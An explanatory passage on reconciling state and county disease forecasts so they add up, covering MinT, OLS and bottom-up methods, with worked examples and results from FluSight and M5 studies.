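When a state and its counties are forecast separately, the county forecasts rarely add up to the state forecast. Suppose a state has two counties, and the forecasts are 100 cases for the state, 60 for county A and 50 for county B. The county forecasts add up to 110. Past forecast errors are independent, with variances of 25 for the state, 100 for county A and 25 for county B.

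There are now two forecasts for county A. The direct one is 60, with a variance of 100. The indirect one is what remains after subtracting county B from the state, 100 − 50 = 50, with a variance of 25 + 25 = 50. The best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance, which gives the direct forecast one third of the weight:

$$\tfrac13\times60+\tfrac23\times50=53.3$$

The same method gives 48.3 for county B and 101.7 for the state. Apart from rounding, the two county forecasts, 53.3 and 48.3, add up to the state forecast. County A's forecast changes the most because it was the least accurate.

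With more counties, the forecaster does all of this at once with matrices. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, give the standard formula:

$$\tilde y=S\,(S^{\top}W^{-1}S)^{-1}S^{\top}W^{-1}\,\hat y$$

Here $\hat y$ contains the original forecasts and $\tilde y$ the reconciled ones. W is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. S is a table of zeros and ones that turns county numbers into numbers for every level. Its rows are (1, 1) for the state, (1, 0) for county A and (0, 1) for county B. The formula finds the county numbers that best fit all three forecasts, giving more weight to the more accurate ones, and adds them up to get the state number. Forecasters call it MinT, for minimum trace, because it minimises the sum of the error variances.

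If the forecaster has no record of past errors, she can treat all the forecasts as equally reliable. This method, ordinary least squares (OLS), moves each number in the example by a third of the gap of 10. The table compares the methods.

| Method | State | County A | County B | Typical error: state | Typical error: A | Typical error: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | 100 | 60 | 50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
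| Bottom-up | 110 | 60 | 50 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Top-down, split 60 to 50 | 100 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 5.0 | about 6.0 | about 5.9 |
| OLS | 103.3 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| MinT | 101.7 | 53.3 | 48.3 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

MinT lowers all three errors, but only because the forecaster's variances are right. If the state forecast really had a variance of 100 and county A's had 25, the reverse of what the forecaster believes, the same weights would raise county A's typical error from 5.0 to 7.6.

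W is hard to estimate when a state has many counties. A state with 60 counties has 61 forecasts, including the one for the state itself, so W contains 1,891 different variances and covariances. A 30-week flu season gives only 30 sets of errors at each horizon, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer than 61 sets can't be inverted. Forecasters usually keep only the variances, or shrink the covariances towards zero.

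MinT also assumes that the forecasts are unbiased given everything known at the origin. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this almost never holds, because forecasters usually predict each series from its own history alone. If every forecast were the best possible one from the same data, they would add up without any adjustment. When they don't, at least one is missing information or contains a mistake. Reconciliation may therefore help mostly by combining the information used in different forecasts. Nguyen and colleagues propose a regression that combines this information directly, which can improve even forecasts that already add up. They report that it beat the older methods on datasets from earlier studies.

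Reconciliation can't remove an error that all the forecasts share, because the counties may still add up perfectly to the state.

### When reconciliation makes a level worse

OLS never increases the total squared error over all levels, whatever the outcome, but it can increase the error at one level. *Improving probabilistic infectious disease forecasting through coherence* (Gibson, Moran and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two equally large regions whose average is the national figure. All three true values are 1, and the forecasts are 0.5 for each region and 1 for the nation. OLS changes all three forecasts to 0.67. The mean squared error falls from 0.17 to 0.11, but the national forecast, which was exactly right, becomes a third too low.

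They then reconciled real FluSight forecasts of the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness in ten US regions and the nation. The data covered three seasons and 83 combinations of model and season. Each forecast's score was the probability it gave to the correct percentage, with that percentage rounded to the nearest 0.1 percentage point. The best reconciliation method improved 79% of the combinations, while the bottom-up method improved only 39%.

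The average gain was tiny, about 0.002 in probability. Only the regions improved, and the median score for the nation fell slightly. The gain at four weeks was about half the gain at one week.

The gain may come from wider forecasts rather than from making the regional and national forecasts agree. The winning method drew random values for each region and the nation independently, then adjusted each set to add up, which made the regional forecasts wider. Gibson and colleagues note that this score penalises overconfident forecasts heavily, so simply widening them might have worked as well. Under a more lenient score that also counts values near the outcome as correct, the same method improved only 53% of the combinations, and a different one improved 90%. The paper also describes its population weights in two opposite ways, so anyone copying the method should try both.

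Results from newer tests are just as mixed. Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026), in *The Nixtlaverse*, reconciled forecasts for all 42,840 Walmart sales series in the M5 data. The table shows the average error relative to the past error of a simple forecast, first across all the series, then for total sales.

| Method | Exponential smoothing, all series | Boosted trees, all series | Exponential smoothing, total | Boosted trees, total |
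|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | 1.031 | 1.476 | 0.653 | 2.163 |
| Bottom-up | 1.029 | 1.653 | 0.677 | 1.723 |
| MinT, variances only | 1.033 | 1.321 | 0.672 | 0.605 |

Reconciliation barely changed the exponential smoothing forecasts and made the forecast of the total slightly worse. The boosted trees' forecast of the total was badly biased, and MinT reconciliation improved their forecasts at every level the paper reports. Adding up the product forecasts also improved the forecast of the total, but raised the error for departments from 1.149 to 5.694. The test covers only one 28-day period, and Sprangers and colleagues have ties to the software they tested, though they report its failures.

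In another of their tests, a neural network had the lowest average error for individual products, but its forecasts added up to only 70% of actual sales. A state that added up county forecasts chosen for their low absolute error could also underestimate its total, as in the earlier example of daily spending.

Reconciliation may also help the smallest areas least. In the simulations in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (2026), most methods reduced the error for totals. At the bottom level, they helped little and sometimes increased the error when there were about 60 series or fewer. Most US states have about a hundred counties or fewer.

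### Small counts, percentages and ranges

Reconciled forecasts are rarely whole numbers, and rounding them can stop the county forecasts from adding up to the state forecast. If the forecast is 0.4 cases for each of 60 counties, the state total is 24, but rounding every county forecast gives a total of zero. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) found that rounding generally increased the error of both bottom-up and MinT forecasts at several levels. A method that searched for the best set of whole numbers avoided this increase. A health department can usually keep the decimals, because an expected 0.4 cases is meaningful.

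Percentages need different constraints because they can't be summed across counties. If flu accounts for 10% of 1,000 emergency visits in one county and 4% of 4,000 in another, the combined figure is 5.2%, which is neither the sum (14%) nor the simple average (7%). When the forecaster also has to predict the number of visits, the relationship is no longer linear and the formula above doesn't apply. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) extends reconciliation to such rates. In its test on labour market data, including unemployment rates, every reconciliation method was more accurate than the unreconciled forecasts one step ahead.

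Ranges are harder still, because correlated errors don't fully cancel in a total. If 60 counties each have a typical error of 10 cases, with a correlation of 0.2, the state total has a typical error of 277 cases. Treating the county errors as independent would give only 77. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) tested this kind of addition on weekly counts for US states, regions and the nation. Addition alone did worse than an existing reconciliation method, and became competitive only after a further adjustment to the combined distribution.

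### Choosing a method

Population matters mainly because it affects how many cases a county can expect. If a county reports about n cases a week, the growth rate between two weeks has a variance of roughly 2/n from chance alone. The county's own growth rate is a better guide than the state's only when 2/n is less than τ², the variance of true growth rates between counties. If the standard deviation τ is 0.1 a week, the county needs more than 200 cases a week. If τ is 0.2, it needs more than 50. If cases come in clusters of four, both thresholds are four times as high.

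A county of 100,000 people reaches the 200-case threshold when there are 200 weekly cases per 100,000, as in the state at the start of this section, but at 50 per 100,000 a county needs 400,000 people to reach it. So for a medium-sized county, it may be better to use the county's own trend at the peak of a bad season and the state's trend for the rest of the year. Partial pooling makes this switch gradual. In a very small county, the forecaster should also average the latest few counts before applying any growth rate.

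A local trend adds less to the forecast when the county's epidemics resemble the state's. The forecaster can compare when past epidemics peaked and how fast they grew in each. If the county contains most of the state's people, or its cases have always risen and fallen with the state's, applying the state's growth rate to the county's current level may be enough. A county that often peaks weeks earlier or later needs its own model, or one fitted to a group of counties with similar epidemics.

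Local data lose much of their advantage as the forecast horizon approaches a month. At one week, the county's current level is the most valuable information, and the forecaster should always use it. At three or four weeks, she can give more weight to the shared trend. She should also widen the state's forecast ranges to allow for local differences, since Kim and colleagues found that unadjusted ranges missed about 40% of outcomes.

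The decision a forecast supports determines which errors matter. A hospital deciding whether to cancel surgery needs the best forecast for its own area, whether or not the county forecasts add up to the state forecast. A state dividing 10,000 courses of an antiviral drug among its counties needs forecasts that add up, so reconciling them is worth the effort even if accuracy hardly changes. If the state cares most about its total, it should check that reconciling hasn't made the forecast of that total worse.

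Before adopting a local model, the county should test it on past seasons against two simple baselines, using only the data that would have been available when each forecast was made. One baseline repeats last week's count, and the other applies the state's forecast growth to that count. The second needs no local model, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Gopalakrishnan and colleagues included it in their comparisons.
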